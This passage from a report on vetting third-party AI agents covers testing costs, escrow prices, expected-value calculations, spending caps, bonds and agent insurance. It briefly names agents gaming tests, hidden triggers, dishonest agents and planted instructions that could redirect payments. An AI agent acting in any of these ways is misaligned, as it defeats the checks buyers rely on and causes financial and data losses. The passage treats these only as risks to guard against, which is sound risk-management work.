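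Long tasks are much more expensive. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, October 2026) gave 15 models up to three hours for each of 77 computer tasks. The cost averaged $48.41 a task and ranged from $3.71 with Hunyuan hy4 to $397.16 with GPT-6 Astra. At that average, 300 tasks would cost about $14,500. These estimates overstate the cost because they leave out the discount for text that a model has already processed. The third hour accounted for 51% of the cost and 21% of the successes, so a two-hour limit would have cut the cost by about half.

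A firm should run a few tasks and check the bill before relying on a published price. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (November 2026) describes a run with a published cost of $489.29 and a recalculated cost of $41.76. The discount for repeated text accounted for the difference.

Ndzomga also cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% by keeping only those that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts had solved. The agents' ranking stayed nearly the same, but the smaller sets of tasks predicted their actual scores much less reliably. A buyer could use this shortcut to compare suppliers, but the insurer couldn't use it to estimate a failure rate.

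Human labor usually costs more than running the model. ContextQA, which sells testing software, repeats a 2026 estimate from CIO magazine of $5 to $50 for a person to review one item. At those rates, reviewing 300 records would cost $1,500 to $15,000. Testing with old letters that have known answers avoids most of that expense, because ordinary software can check the records against those answers. Writing new tasks also costs money. In *EnactToM* (May 2026), producing one good task automatically cost about $1 to $10 and took one to two hours.

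### The price of escrow and audits

In February 2025, Virginia's state technology agency told public buyers to expect to pay about $1,000 to $2,000 a year for software escrow (*Guidance on Source Code Escrow and Escrow Agreements*). EscrowTech's *Software escrow pricing & cost*, Codekeeper's *Escrow pricing* and the Danish Escrow Institute's *Price List Standard Escrow* give more detailed prices.

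| Company and date | Basic escrow | Checking the deposit |
|---|---|---|
| EscrowTech, November 2026 | $1,595 a year, plus $995 to set up | From $295 for a file list; more than a year's fee for a full build |
| Codekeeper, November 2026 | $189 a month per application, plus $499 to set up | $419 a month for a plan with up to four automated rebuilds a year; from $12,000 for a recovery by specialists |
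| Danish Escrow Institute, 2025 | 6,050 kroner a year, plus 19,000 to open | 1,500 kroner an hour for an inspection |

These prices are for ordinary software. Codekeeper's $12,000 exercise comes closest to testing an agent, because its specialists restore the software and then test the business functions the customer names. A test of an agent's behaviour would probably cost more, since someone would also have to design the tasks and judge the results.

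Either side can pay for escrow. VITA points out an advantage in the customer paying, which is that a bankrupt supplier may stop.

Auditors usually quote for each job. Delve's alleged prices of $6,000 to $15,000 are a poor guide to what a careful examination costs.

### When a test pays for itself

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sound deal gains a firm $10,000 and a deal with a bad agent loses it $50,000. One agent in ten is bad. A test catches 70% of bad agents and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones. The firm's expected gains are

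without the test: 0.9 × $10,000 − 0.1 × $50,000 = $4,000

with the test: 0.9 × 0.95 × $10,000 − 0.1 × 0.3 × $50,000 = $7,050

The test is therefore worth $3,050 before its own cost. If it takes 300 trials at $2 each, it costs $600 and leaves the firm $2,450 better off. The firm could afford about $10 a trial, which would cover automatic scoring but not much human review.

The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

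| Assumption changed | What the test is worth before its cost |
|---|---|
| None | $3,050 |
| Gains and losses are 100 times smaller | About $30 |
| Gaming cuts detection from 70% to 10% | $50 |
| 20% of agents are bad | $4,600 |
| 1% of agents are bad | Nothing |

When 20% of agents are bad, the firm would refuse the deal without a test, so testing makes a profitable deal possible. When 1% are bad, an agent that fails the test is still about 88% likely to be good. The firm should then go ahead whatever the result, so the test isn't worth paying for.

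Repeated deals make a test more valuable only if the agent's mistakes go unnoticed. Suppose the firm places 1,000 small orders a year, gaining $100 on each with a good agent and losing $500 on each with a bad one. If nobody would notice a bad agent all year, the test is worth about $30,500. But if the firm would notice the first failure and stop, a bad agent would cost it only $500. The firm would then do better to start ordering without a test, because the test would turn away 5% of good agents, each worth $100,000 a year.

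### Ways to limit the loss

A spending cap limits the loss from a bad deal, whether the agent is dishonest, faulty or under someone else's control. Reid and colleagues recommend a limit for each counterparty, along with circuit breakers that stop an agent if it acts too often or uses too many resources. Some payment systems already include such limits. Coinbase's wallets for agents let developers cap the amount and rate of spending, according to DeFi Rate's *AI Agents Can Trade Markets While You Sleep*. The cap has to cover total spending, because a $1,000 limit on each order doesn't stop an agent from placing 50 orders.

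Narrow permissions work similarly. If the insurer's agent can draft a record but can't release a payment, a planted instruction alone can't cause a payment.

Human approval is most useful just before a step that the firm can't reverse. Reid and colleagues note that it slows the system and makes it harder to scale. At $5 a review, approving all of an insurer's 10,000 letters a year would cost $50,000, while approving only the 200 largest payments would cost $1,000. Reid and colleagues also suggest that both agents state the terms in a fixed format before committing, so that people or software can spot a mismatch. A cancellation period gives each firm time to withdraw, but it helps only if somebody looks at the deal before the period ends.

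With payment on delivery, the supplier isn't paid until the work is done. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard way to do this for agents, in which a neutral account holds the fee and releases it when the result passes an agreed check. That suits a report or a delivery of servers, but it doesn't protect a customer that has to hand over money before the agent can start, as with a trading agent. For those jobs, an underwriter would charge a premium, could require the supplier to lock up collateral, and would repay the customer after an agreed type of failure.

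A warranty is the supplier's promise to repair the work or pay for a loss, so it is worth only as much as the supplier can pay. With a bond, a third party promises to pay if the supplier doesn't perform, which gives that party a reason to investigate the supplier before issuing the bond. Hua and colleagues point out that construction already relies on bonds.

### What agent insurance covers

In February 2026, the voice software company ElevenLabs (2026) announced what it called a first-of-its-kind insurance policy for AI agents. It obtained the policy through AIUC-1 certification, after 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories. ElevenLabs gives the example of an agent giving a customer incorrect information. The policy covers financial losses from invented answers, leaked data and unauthorised advice, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with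 ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with AIUC's co-founder. The insured company chooses the three to five risks that worry it most.

ElevenLabs' announcement gives no premium, payment limit or list of exclusions. It also does not state whether a customer that loses money can claim directly. A buyer should find out all of this before treating a supplier's policy as protection.

Armilla sells AI insurance with limits of up to $25 million. It covers, among other things, agents' incorrect decisions, failures to pass a problem to a person, and data leaks. Much of this insurance is for claims that others bring against the insured company. If the supplier holds such a policy, the insurer using its agent may still have to prove that the supplier was at fault. The supplier could reply that the insurer set the agent up badly. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent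 risks multiply* predicts that such disputes will be common. Records from a trial of the agent would help settle them because they show which configuration worked.

A firm's existing insurance may not cover losses caused by an AI agent. Most cyber policies are written for security events such as break-ins, but an agent can cause a loss using access that the firm gave it. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reported in August that cyber insurers were mostly clarifying their wording instead of adding exclusions. Some were discussing exclusions for failures that hit many firms at once, and some might not count it as a cyber loss when an agent working as designed makes a costly decision. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions are spreading in other kinds of business insurance. The law firm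 Ropes & Gray says that insurers don't always use the exclusions they file with regulators, but could introduce them at the next renewal.

Insurance limits matter as much as exclusions. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* warns that insurance with $5 million in total cover might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim.

Insurance also doesn't make bad agents rarer. In the invented example, the expected loss is $5,000 per deal, so an insurer that knew only the averages would have to charge at least that much, half the gain from a sound deal. It could charge less for good agents if it knew which ones they were. Fortune reported that AIUC's prices would reflect how safe each system is. But someone still has to test the agent, and the buyer pays for that indirectly.

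### Do these protections make testing unnecessary?

For many purchases, other protections are cheaper than testing. Suppose payment on delivery cuts the loss from a bad agent in the example from $50,000 to $5,000 in delay and staff time. The firm then expects to gain $8,500 without a test, compared with $6,450 if it relies on the $600 test alone. Using both would reduce the expected gain to $7,800, because the firm would pay for the test and reject some good agents to prevent a loss that is now small. With these numbers, adding the test is worthwhile only if a bad agent would still cost the firm more than $15,000 with the other protections in place.

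Caps and held-back payments also keep working if the supplier games the test or changes the agent afterwards, and they limit the damage from a hidden trigger.

The case is much weaker for confidential data. Reid and colleagues stress that once data reaches another organisation, its owner can't undo the leak or control what happens next. A refund doesn't make a medical letter private again. They suggest letting an agent work with placeholders while separate software fills in the real names. That would help in many jobs, but the insurer's agent has to read the bank details to extract them. The insurer should therefore test for leaks before sending any real letters, and then send only those the agent needs.

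Most of these protections also miss errors that add up slowly. If 1% of 10,000 letters a year led to wrong payments averaging $500, the insurer would lose $50,000 a year in amounts too small to reach a cap. By the time anyone noticed, the cancellation period would be over and the supplier would have been paid. Even with payment on delivery, the insurer can judge a record only by comparing it with the letter, so it needs known-answer tasks or a sample of checked work whichever contract it signs.

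An insolvent supplier can't honour a warranty. A promise to repay $50,000 is worth $20,000 if the chance of collecting is 40%, and it may be worth less from a careless supplier with many other claims against it. Money in a neutral account, a bond or a paid-up insurance policy is more reliable, so long as the terms cover the loss.

It makes sense to apply the cheap limits first, then work out how much the firm could still lose and use that figure to decide whether to test. At the rates in the invented example, a $600 test pays for itself when a bad agent could cost the firm about $10,000, and a $12,000 test when it could cost about $200,000. That assumes the gain from a good deal grows in proportion to the possible loss.

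The table below uses those figures as rough boundaries. It is an inference from the costs and evidence above, not an established standard. The possible loss should include leaked data and all errors that could build up before anyone noticed.

| Possible loss after caps | Can the firm undo the damage? | One deal or many? | Reasonable checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $10,000 | Yes | One | Confirm who the counterparty is and pay on delivery |
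| Under $10,000 | Yes | Many | Start with small orders, cap the total and check a random sample of results |
| Under $10,000 | No | One | Have a person approve the final step and share as little data as possible |
| Under $10,000 | No | Many | Run a short known-answer test, then check a sample of live work |
| $10,000 to $200,000 | Yes | Either | Have a person approve the terms, hold back payment and run practice negotiations if the price is uncertain |
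| $10,000 to $200,000 | No | One | Run about 300 known-answer tasks, require a bond and have a person approve the final step |
| $10,000 to $200,000 | No | Many | Run about 300 known-answer tasks, retest after updates and read the full report behind any certificate |
| Over $200,000 | Yes | Either | Run a full trial, review the supplier's audit reports and insurance, and release payment in stages |
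| Over $200,000 | No | Either | Use a neutral tester, demand evidence that the live agent matches the tested one, and have a person decide each irreversible step |
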